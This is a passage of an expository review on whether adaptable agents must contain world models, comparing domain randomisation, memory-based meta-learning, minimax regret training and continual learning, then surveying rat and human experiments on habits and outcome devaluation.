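In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on both. A causal model of the environment specifies which variables affect which others, and how, so it can be used to predict what will happen if something outside the system alters one of them. Richens and Everitt represent a change in the environment, or distribution shift, as an alteration of this kind, such as fixing a variable's value or adding a constant to it. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best achievable.

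They prove that if an agent's regret is small after every such shift, and after every random mixture of shifts, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility from the agent's decisions alone. The model's error is proportional to the regret when the regret is small, and if the agent is optimal, the model is exact. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

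The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches. Suppose decision A beats decision B by 3 units before a shift and loses by 1 unit after it. If the shift occurs with probability q, the two are equally good when 3(1 − q) = q, which gives q = 0.75. An observer who sees an optimal agent switch at 0.75 learns that A's advantage before the shift is three times its disadvantage after it. With enough switching points, the observer can determine the whole model.

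The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This excludes mazes, where each move affects where the agent is next, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.
- At least one possible change in the environment alters the best decision. Otherwise a fixed decision would be enough.
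- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, in which a variable affects the outcome without affecting its expected utility.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred, and its utility function stays the same.

Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To make good decisions from the first day, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. They point out that an agent that had to discover the shift for itself would need to know at least as much, so assuming a known shift doesn't weaken their conclusion. However, the assumption leaves open how an agent would notice a change.

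Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal but keep the environment's transition probabilities fixed. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent fully observes the current state. A goal of depth n combines up to n sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then take that action". On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

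From such an agent's choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate's error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method in effect offers the agent bets. Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.75. The agent's goal is either to press a left button and then succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, or to press a right button and then succeed more than k times. A competent agent should press right when k is 50 and left when k is 90. It will switch at a value of k close to 75, which gives an estimate of the probability. If the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 0.065 for goals of depth 100 and 0.020 for depth 1,000.

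Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents mastered goals of greater depth n, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely on some goals.

A short-sighted agent need not contain a model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach on the very next step while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. An agent with only one goal may also need little knowledge. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that the optimal policy for a single reward contains s log m bits of information about a world with s states and m actions. At the fork, that is the one bit needed to identify which turn gives more reward. With 20 states and 5 actions it is about 46 bits,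 whereas a full description of that world contains 2,000 transition probabilities. Reinforcement towards one reward can therefore produce excellent behaviour from very little knowledge, as the executer view would lead us to expect.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully see. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average across the test goals. Neither change removes the basic theorem's assumption that transition probabilities are fixed.

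Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always rise together. An agent can predict both, and reach any goal that involves them, without knowing which causes which. But if someone holds a flame to the thermometer, the agent needs to know this to predict that the room will stay cold. An agent that can handle any new goal in a familiar world may therefore still fail when the world changes.

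### Models with gaps

Real agents are rarely good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent's policy is at all short of optimal and depends only on its current state and goal, then for any margin, some sufficiently deep goal will make it fail by that margin. They therefore test each transition separately instead of requiring general competence. If the agent does well on goals designed to isolate one transition, its choices must accurately reflect that transition's probability. For a probability of 0.75, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 100, their formula limits the error to 0.030, less than half the 0.065 from the general theorem. Where the agent does badly, its behaviour is compatible with inaccurate models of the world.

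One demonstration used a maze with 625 states and an agent that planned from an incomplete map. Each transition was tested to see whether the agent understood it. When a key and a door were at transitions that had passed the test, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The test requires the true transition probabilities, or good estimates of them, so someone has to know how the world works independently of the agent. After the world changes, an earlier pass shows only that the agent understood how that transition used to work.

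Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. An agent that performs well across a range of tasks must contain an accurate model of its affordances, the actions it can usefully take in each state, but it need not model other actions accurately.

Leaving out useless actions greatly reduces the amount of searching that planning requires. If a task requires one particular sequence of five actions, and ten actions are available at each step, random search needs 10⁵ = 100,000 attempts on average. With only three useful actions to choose from at each step, it needs 3⁵ = 243. In a small simulated experiment with three blocks on a table, a search that used a language model to predict the result of every action found no reward in four simulations. A search restricted to the actions that the language model judged possible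 needed 2.75 simulations on average to find a reward.

However, if the task needs an action that the partial model omits, the search will never succeed. This is a serious weakness when the environment changes, because a change can make a previously useless action essential. Khetarpal and colleagues propose giving the omitted actions a small probability, adjusted to the task. In the example above, their formula gives an upper limit of about 8,600 attempts, many more than 243 but far fewer than 100,000.

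### From containing a model to coping with change

The theorems establish what an adaptable agent must have learned, but not that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt say that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it will still fail to learn one if its data do not determine the model. For example, an agent that has only seen the thermometer and the room warm up together cannot tell from this which causes the other. More data of the same kind will not help, but intervening on either would, as would suitable background assumptions.

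A policy can also contain a model that the agent never uses. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Someone who knows the fork and its rooms could work out the best move for every possible goal and write the answers in a table. An agent that follows the table will reach any goal, and an observer could recover a map of the rooms from its choices. But when the corridors swap, the table stays the same, and the agent follows directions for the old layout. The agent has a world model in the theorem's sense but no means of updating it. Calling both this table and the planner's map "world models" makes the theorem seem to support the planning view more than it does.

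The recovered model also describes the world in which the agent proved competent. The 2025 theorem assumes that transitions never change, so it gives no guarantee about an agent's accuracy after they do. Richens and colleagues expect that agents will need some online learning in domains too complex to model in advance. A planner with an outdated model can be as wrong as an agent that relies on cached values, as Dyna-Q was when a shortcut opened in its maze.

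One response is to include the possibility of change in the model. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that keeps probabilities both for its current state and for which version of the environment it is in. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state.) Nayebi proves that if the test tasks come from several regimes, an agent that does well on average must keep some internal record of which regime it is in. But it need not make distinctions that those tasks don't require.

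At the fork, such a planner might assign 95% probability to the usual layout and 5% to swapped corridors. It turns left and arrives in room B. Only a swap would explain this, so on the next trip it turns right and reaches room A. One trip is enough to correct its map because its model already included the possibility of a swap, whereas the planner that corrected its map one corridor at a time had to see where both corridors led. If corridor 1 had led to a new room C, neither layout would have fitted, and the planner would have had to explore.

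## Two views that put the remedy in training: more variety, or learning that never stops

Training might prepare an agent for change without anyone having to build the possible changes into its world model. Some researchers want to train the agent in many versions of its environment before deployment. Others want it to keep learning for as long as it acts.

### Varying the simulator

The standard way to add variety is domain randomisation. Engineers often train robots in simulation, where falls do no damage, but a simulator's friction, masses and motor delays never quite match the real ones. Domain randomisation picks these values at random from set ranges and changes them every episode or every few episodes. A policy that depends on one exact value of friction then gets less reward, so training favours behaviour that works across the range.

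*GzDRL* (2026) reports a small example in which a simulated drone balances an inverted pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physical parameters, and another trained while the simulator rescaled the mass, inertia and motor response times by up to 10% every ten episodes. The second policy averaged slightly less in training, 398 against 428. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters, it averaged 643 against the first policy's 440, although scores varied widely between episodes.

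The benefit of varied training depends on which quantities vary. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports tests of three policies on a real robot walking up an incline. With the policy trained without randomisation, the robot fell in nine of ten trials. With a policy whose training had varied friction and some properties of the robot, but not the slope, it fell in some trials and succeeded in others. The third policy, which could cross uneven ground, had practised on slopes of up to 20 degrees, introduced in stages. Varying friction and the robot's properties gave some protection against a change in slope, but less than practice on slopes did.

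*ZEST* (2026), which describes a controller for athletic robots, warns that too much randomisation can make a policy overly conservative or aggressive. A policy that cannot tell which version of the world it is in has to use one behaviour for all of them. Suppose that each training episode at the fork has ten trips, and a coin toss before each episode decides whether room A is on the left or the right, with room B on the other side. Room A gives a reward of 10 and room B gives 6. A policy without memory averages 8 per trip whatever it does, or 80 per episode. A policy with memory can go left on the first trip and switch sides if it receives 6. It averages 8 on the first trip and gets 10 on each of the other nine, for an average total of 98.

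### Adapting with frozen weights

A frozen agent can still follow a rule such as "go left, and switch if the reward is 6", because the rule never changes. Training agents to adapt quickly to new tasks is called meta-reinforcement learning, and the idea of doing it through memory is about ten years old. According to *CoRMA* (2026), the 2016 system RL² learned a way of adapting in the hidden state of a recurrent network (a network whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next). MAML, from 2017, instead needs a few weight updates for each new task.

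The memory-based method works as follows:

1. The training program draws a task from a large set and does not tell the policy which one it has drawn.
2. The policy attempts the task several times. At each step it receives the current state, its own last action and the last reward, and it keeps its memory between attempts.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts. A poor first attempt is worthwhile if it shows the policy how to do better in the rest.
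4. After training on many tasks, the engineers freeze the weights. From then on, a new task changes only the contents of the memory.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a policy can adapt within a single episode only if it can work out the current dynamics from less history than the episode contains. Walking robots meet this condition easily because every step provides information about the body and the ground.

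Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained a single policy in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two legs, four legs or wheels. The policy never received a description of the robot it was controlling. It used a transformer, the type of network behind language models. With six layers, it can use up to about 18 seconds of past movement, while most earlier controllers used a few hundred milliseconds.

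They then tested it in simulation on ten existing robots that were not in the training set, scoring each from 0 to 1 by how far it moved towards a random goal. The policy averaged 0.96 straight away and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, close to the 0.99 of policies trained for each robot separately. Variety in training was not enough without a memory that could make use of it. A recurrent network of an older design, trained the same way, averaged only 0.37, and a transformer that received a description of the body but remembered only 64 time steps averaged 0.78.

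Liu and colleagues also altered real robots while the policy was running. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds, although no robot in training had three legs. When they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it began to move along with large swings of its thighs. These demonstrations come without success rates, but they show that a frozen policy can handle changes that its training did not include. The approach needed about 500 times the computation of a policy for one robot, and people had to design the space of possible robots by hand.

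All of these are transition changes, because the robot's task was always to move as commanded. The policy's memory holds past states and actions but no rewards, so it could detect that its wheels had locked but not that moving forward was no longer rewarded. RL²-style policies receive their rewards as an input, so in principle they can learn to respond to both kinds of change.

Policies of that kind have also begun to handle unfamiliar types of task. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, report a success rate of just over 50% on simulated robot-arm tasks from families absent from training. Their agent uses gradient steps to train a small model in its memory as it acts, so only its other weights are frozen. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the approach to a language model, which practises on games such as Minesweeper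 and is then tested on others such as Mastermind.

### Training on the worst cases

Domain randomisation rewards good average performance, so a rare version of the world has little influence on training even if it later becomes common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose it is somewhere else in 1% of the mazes. Ignoring discounting, a mouse that always heads for the corner averages about 0.99, and one that looks for the cheese averages 1. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may produce either mouse. Once the cheese is always elsewhere, the mouse that heads for the corner earns almost nothing.

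Their remedy is to train on regret, measured separately for each maze:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is a level (one particular version of the environment), V(π, θ) is policy π's expected reward on that level, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all mixes of levels. We can picture an adversary who studies the policy and then chooses the levels. For the mouse that heads for the corner, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret is 1. Training on those mazes strongly favors looking for the cheese.

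The adversary has to maximise regret, not just minimise reward. In a maze with no route to the cheese, every policy scores 0, so an adversary trained only to lower scores could generate only impossible mazes, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Regret in such a maze is zero, because no policy could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that maximising average reward permits this failure. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward, and let ε be how far below the best possible average reward a policy may be when training stops. If α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this standard but pursues the wrong goal after the environment changes, losing a substantial amount of the intended reward. The theorem does not show that training will find that policy.

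They also prove that minimax regret rules out the failure. Any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum earns within ε of the best possible reward on every mix of the levels. They assume in the proof that the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in all of them. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mix. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best possible reward on every mix must be within ε of the minimax regret optimum.

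They tested the idea in three grid worlds. In each, pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a mistaken one usually led to the same behaviour. They call the levels where the behaviour differed "distinguishing levels". They varied the share of these levels in training, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share at which agents trained with domain randomisation began to pursue the intended goal.

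| Environment | Intended goal | Mistaken goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests, using keys | collect keys | 10% |

The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent's regret seems high and train the agent on them. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best method combined ACCEL, which also edits stored levels to make new ones, with a program that calculated the highest possible score for each level. It succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

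Outside a grid world, such a program is rarely available. The practical substitute compares the agent's current score on a level with its best score so far on that level. In Keys and Chests, this worked so badly that ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom reached a high score by luck. Its best score therefore stayed low, and the estimated regret was small. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could find them only if its edits could create them.

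The guarantee also has limits that better estimates would not remove. It covers only levels the designers can generate, and it holds only if the reward signal is correct in the rare ones. It concerns a single, fixed goal, so a mouse with very low regret would go on finding the cheese efficiently even if the cheese became poisonous.

### Changes outside the training range

The strongest reason to doubt this approach is that designers choose the variety, and real conditions can fall outside it. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) shows how easily this can happen. For one four-legged robot, training varied floor friction from 0.4 to 1.0 and torso weight by up to 1 kg either way. The researchers then set test conditions with friction of 0.1 to 0.2 and torso loads of 5 to 10 kg, which are extreme but physically ordinary. According to Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond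 Domain Randomization*, policies trained with fixed ranges perform worse when loads or friction fall outside those ranges. Their two-legged robots coped with an oiled surface and a load of 80% of the robot's weight by adapting a learned model of the dynamics to the new conditions, rather than by training over wider ranges.

A frozen policy that adapts through memory is less exposed, as the robot with the locked knee shows. However, training may not determine how it will behave in a case that never arose. In the coin-toss version of the fork, one rule is "go left; if that pays 6, go right from then on". Another is "go left; if that pays 6, try right, then keep to whichever paid more". Both average 98 in training. If room A is then on the right but empty, the first rule collects a total of 6 over ten trips, while the second collects 54. Training did not favour the second rule. It would have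 if some of the rooms had been empty, but the designers would have had to think of including such cases.

### A world bigger than the agent

The rival view starts from the claim that designers can never think of everything. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this the big world hypothesis in 2024. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues argue in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) that an agent in a big world may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep updating an approximate one. On this view, any fixed policy is temporary, because it suits at most the part of the world the agent has been dealing with.

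This argument holds even if the world itself does not change. In an unchanging city of 1,000 streets, a courier who can remember only 50 and moves to a new district each month would do best to keep replacing the streets in memory with new ones. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, make this precise by limiting how much information about the past an agent can hold. They call an environment nonstationary relative to an agent if new observations keep providing information about the future that the agent has not stored.

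They split the agent's prediction error into two parts. One comes from failing to learn useful new information, and the other from discarding information that would have been useful later. An agent that stops learning in such an environment must make the first kind of error. An agent that keeps learning must discard something to make room, but this adds no error if the discarded information no longer helps predict the future, as with the streets of a district the courier has left for good.

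Kumar and colleagues acknowledge an exception. If everything the agent has seen is equally informative about the future, ignoring new information may be as good as replacing old information with it. Limited capacity therefore makes endless learning worthwhile only if recent experience is a better guide than older experience.

In one type of environment that Kumar and colleagues consider, a bigger agent makes less error but never eliminates it. Error there is inversely proportional to capacity, so ten times the capacity leaves a tenth of the error. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an agent of any size is limited because it is part of its world. They model the world as a system that can run any computer program, such as Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules), and the agent as a finite pattern inside it. The pattern has finitely many internal states,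 so it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs.

That is true, but it does not show that the agent will need any of those sequences. Lewandowski and colleagues introduce an objective called interactivity to show that learning should never stop. In its practical form, it measures how much an agent's continued learning reduces its prediction errors, compared with a copy that has stopped learning. They prove that an agent pursuing this objective must keep learning to do as well as it can. But an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition, so the theorem has little bearing on agents that pursue other goals, such as food or profit.

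### A definition of never stopping

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a reinforcement-learning problem continual "if the best agents never stop learning". To define stopping, they first choose a basis, which is a set of simple agents, such as all the policies that a certain network can represent. They treat learning as switching between members of the basis in response to experience, so an agent stops learning if it settles on one member for good.

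Their example is a grid world with ten hidden versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step the version changes with probability 0.001, so each lasts 1,000 steps on average. They compared two agents that update cached values, one with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and one with a rate that falls to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant rate earned more on average, as expected from the fork calculation.

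This experiment does not decide between more variety and endless learning, because neither agent could remember recent events when choosing. A frozen policy with memory, trained on all ten versions, might recognise each one when it returned. Whether such a policy has "stopped learning" depends on the basis. A frozen agent that keeps switching between "always go left" and "always go right" is a continual learner if the basis contains only those two policies, but it stopped learning when its training ended if the basis contains every possible setting of its weights. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and prove that changing the basis can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. They argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because the network that engineers have the resources to build usually provides an obvious basis. Their definition makes the view precise but does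 not show that weights have to change.

### Learning in use

By 2026, Sutton and Javed had founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is far more complex than any simulator or agent. Sutton considers the phrase "continual learning" redundant, since in his view all learning is continual. The walking robots are evidence against a strong version of their position, because the robots' policy learned entirely in simulation and still worked on real machines. But walking is a small part of the world, and its physics is unusually well understood.

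Their approach still includes planning. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes an agent that plans with a world model and keeps learning in every component, including the model. The agent also learns a separate learning rate for each weight, which would avoid the need for a single rate. At the fork, choosing a single rate meant accepting either slow correction or overreaction to one unlucky visit.

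The fullest case for applying the idea to working systems comes from Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*. They list four reasons why a policy goes out of date in use:

- The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes.
- Outside conditions change, for example as seasons pass or machinery wears.
- People change what they want from the agent.
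- Situations arise that never came up in training.

Their claim covers only agents that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after deployment and cannot reach the best policy with the resources they have. A checkers program that has solved the game, for example, has no need to keep learning. They argue that freezing the policy wastes information when both conditions hold. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy failed as friction built up, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance.

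Behdin and colleagues also describe two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers collect feedback and update the model every one and a half to two hours. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. The ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system in 2021 that learns from each match between driver and passenger, and credits it with over $30 million a year in extra revenue. They do not compare either system with a frozen copy of itself, so these figures do not show how much continued learning helped.

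Many companies already retrain their models periodically. Behdin and colleagues accept that this can count as continual learning, but object that people usually decide when to retrain, often only after performance has fallen. They also grant that an agent adapting through its memory could in principle qualify, but consider it an open question whether a limited memory is enough for the agent to explore and work out which of its actions led to a reward.

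The main argument against learning in use is that it can make an agent worse. Suppose that room A at the fork still gives a reward of 10, but its sensor breaks and reports 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the caching agent stops choosing room A after five visits, just as it did when the room was really empty. It then collects 6 per trip, whereas a frozen agent would have kept choosing room A and collecting 10. If the caching agent never explores, it will not find out when someone repairs the sensor. Even when feedback is accurate, an agent may overwrite something it will need again, and long training can leave a network less able to learn (loss of plasticity).

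Another advantage of a fixed policy is that engineers can test it thoroughly before they release it. Behdin and colleagues answer that the test results go out of date along with the policy, so freezing it isn't safe either. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that engineers can switch to if the learner misbehaves. Lyft's engineers admitted that an algorithm that can update itself is difficult to trust. Before they released their system worldwide, they compared policies by alternating between them in live operation, but those trials did not cover the new policy that each later update produces.

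## Does practice make behaviour insensitive to its outcome? Evidence from rats and people

All four views assume that reinforced behaviour can continue after its outcome has lost its value. Psychologists have tested this in rats since about 1980, and more recently in people. Most of them distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it wants an outcome and expects the action to bring it. A habit is a response that the surroundings trigger, whatever the outcome is now worth. The usual theory predicts that long practice turns goal-directed actions into habits.

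### The outcome devaluation test

Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reviews the early experiments by the psychologists Adams and Dickinson. A typical one has four stages:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. The experimenter gives half the rats free pellets and then injects them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, so that they develop an aversion to the pellets. The other rats get no pellets at this stage and a harmless injection. (In some experiments, rats instead eat the food until they are full.)
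3. All the rats return to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts their presses.
4. The lever delivers pellets again. If the aversion has taken hold, the rats that were ill should now press less than the others.

The third stage is the test, and it has to run without rewards. If presses brought pellets, a rat that relied on a cached value would taste them, dislike them and press less, just as the caching agent at the fork stopped turning left after enough empty visits. Without pellets, the rat can't learn from pressing that the outcome is now bad. Unrewarded presses may still lower the cached value, but they do so for both groups. If the rats with the aversion press less than the others, they must be combining two facts they already know, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting.

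In the experiment that made the test famous, reported by Adams in 1982, rats earned either 100 or 500 pellets, one for each lever press. In the unrewarded test, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed significantly less than the others if they had earned 100 pellets, but about as much if they had earned 500. Once the lever delivered pellets again, rats with the aversion pressed less than the others after either amount of training, so the aversion had worked in both groups.

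Adams then tried to find out which part of the longer training mattered. Some rats had to press several times for each pellet, so they pressed about 500 times but earned only 100 pellets. They remained sensitive to devaluation if their training took two days, but not if it took ten. Other rats received 500 pellets but earned only 100 of them, getting the rest free while the lever was out of reach. They were also insensitive to devaluation. Repetition alone therefore cannot explain the effect, although it may contribute.

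The rule for earning rewards also affects whether behaviour becomes insensitive to its outcome. On a ratio schedule, a reward comes after a certain number of presses, so an animal that presses ten times as fast earns ten times as much. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If the wait is random and averages 30 seconds, pressing every second earns only about 16% more than pressing every ten seconds. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that rats trained on interval schedules became insensitive to devaluation, while rats given the same amount of training on ratio schedules remained sensitive.

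### Contingency degradation

The companion test, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome as desirable as before but weakens or reverses its dependence on the action. A common measure of that dependence is

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

Suppose pressing a key brings a reward with probability 0.6 and not pressing never does. Then ΔP is 0.6. If free rewards raise the probability of reward without pressing to 0.6, ΔP is zero and pressing makes no difference to the chance of reward. If they raise it to 0.9, ΔP is −0.3 and every press reduces the expected reward. An omission test is a strong form of this procedure in which rewards arrive by themselves and pressing delays them.

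Devaluation changes the reward, whereas contingency degradation changes the transitions. In a degradation test, the animal usually experiences the new arrangement, so even an agent that relies on cached values will eventually stop pressing. An animal that keeps pressing for a long time may be relying on a stored action, or its cached values may be adjusting slowly.

Nelson describes an omission experiment that Dickinson and colleagues published in 1998. Rats earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. The experimenters then added free sugar solution, and pressing one of the levers delayed its delivery. The rats with less training pressed that lever less than the other, while those with more training did not distinguish between the two.

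Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern with both tests. They held the mice's heads still so that future studies can image individual brain cells while a habit forms. The mice pressed a lever for chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink, and they spent either the last two or the last seven days of training on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. Each mouse then had two unrewarded tests, one after drinking its fill of the flavour it had been earning and one after drinking the other flavour, to control for general fullness. Across 27 mice, those with two days of this training pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had been earning than after drinking the other, while those with seven days showed no significant difference (p = 0.63).

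In the omission test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the 20-second wait. Over an hour, the mice with seven days' training pressed more and collected fewer drinks. They also pressed more in an unrewarded test the next day.

Manusky and colleagues then used a drug to suppress activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that researchers associate with habits. Mice with seven days' training became sensitive to both changes again. Their long practice had not erased what they knew about the lever and the drink. (This experiment shared some control mice with the first, so the two are not fully independent.)

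Research on another brain region supports the same conclusion. Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, confirmed that rats normally lose their sensitivity to devaluation with extended training. According to Nelson, rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, kept this sensitivity, and temporarily shutting down the region after training restored it. The rats whose sensitivity returned had stored enough to choose well but had not been using it, which does not fit the usual explanation that the learner never stored the reason its behaviour worked.

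### Rats that do not follow the pattern

Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats at four points in training on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. One group of 11 rats had 2 daily sessions, another group of 11 had 8, and a group of 10 had 16 and then continued to 31. The rats were insensitive to devaluation after 2 and 8 sessions, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31.

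The early insensitivity was probably not habit. When Iguchi and colleagues offered a second, unfamiliar lever, rats with two sessions pressed both levers without a significant preference, while rats with 31 sessions pressed almost only the one they knew. Iguchi and colleagues suggest that the beginners were still exploring. The press rates also support a simpler explanation, that the beginners may have pressed too little for devaluation to make a visible difference. Rats with 2, 8 and 16 sessions pressed at similar rates for devalued food, but those with 16 pressed more when they still wanted the food.

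The late insensitivity is also uncertain, because it rests on a non-significant result (p = 0.18) in ten rats that had already taken the test once. Other laboratories have found sensitivity after very few sessions. Iguchi and colleagues suggest that their own results may differ because their albino strain learned more slowly, or because feeding rats until they are full has a different effect from making them ill. Even so, their results show that failing a single devaluation test is not enough to identify a habit.

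Some rats stay sensitive to the outcome however long they train. Nelson reports that Colwill and Rescorla gave rats several actions and rewards, with much more practice on some actions than on others. They found in 1985 that devaluing the rewards reduced the more practised and less practised actions equally. In a 1988 experiment, extra practice even increased sensitivity. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Delamater reports training rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days. Both groups were equally goal-directed on an overall measure of performance.

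Having more than one option may explain some of these results. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) proposes that an animal plans only when better information is worth the time it takes. If the animal has been earning two units of reward per second and planning takes half a second, it gives up one unit by planning. After long practice with a single lever, the animal is almost certain that pressing beats not pressing, so planning would rarely change its choice. With two equally good levers, it remains unsure which is better, so planning stays worthwhile. Daw, Niv and Dayan's model makes a similar prediction, but because the cache learns slowly. Keramati and colleagues tested their explanation only in simulations.

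Habits also seem to depend on stable conditions. Nelson found that they developed as rats settled into a steady rate of pressing. When Nelson changed the schedule or the size of the reward after long training, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Unexpected change may therefore restore flexibility, as Daw and colleagues predicted, at least when the animal experiences the change directly.

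Evidence from rodents supports a limited version of the claim that learned behaviour repeats what once worked. Long practice can make an action insensitive to its outcome, but this is not a general rule. The effect is most reliable when one action has earned one reward under stable conditions.

### Five failures to produce habits in people

For years, only one experiment appeared to show the same effect of practice in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

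de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits through practice. Two of the attempts were close copies of the 2009 experiment. In the others, people pressed pedals to avoid shocks or noises, or keys to collect coins in a computer game. The last column of the table shows how many times better "longer training makes no difference to sensitivity" predicted the data than "it does". (Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor.)

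| Experiment | People | Training compared | What lost its value | Support for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock avoidance | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | a shock, once the electrodes were disconnected | 1.8 to 1 |
| Noise avoidance | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | a noise, once the earpiece was off | 1.4 to 1 |
| Coin game | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | coins that now cost points | 4.0 to 1 |
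| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | a snack eaten until unwanted | 4.0 to 1 |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | a snack eaten until unwanted | no effect of training found |

The first two results are weak evidence either way, but people in all of the first four experiments clearly adjusted to the change in value. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected electrodes by 74%, compared with 2% for the signal that still mattered. In New York, people who trained for three days pressed 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for those who trained for one day, but were no less sensitive to the change in value.

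### Habits after one day, or no habits at all

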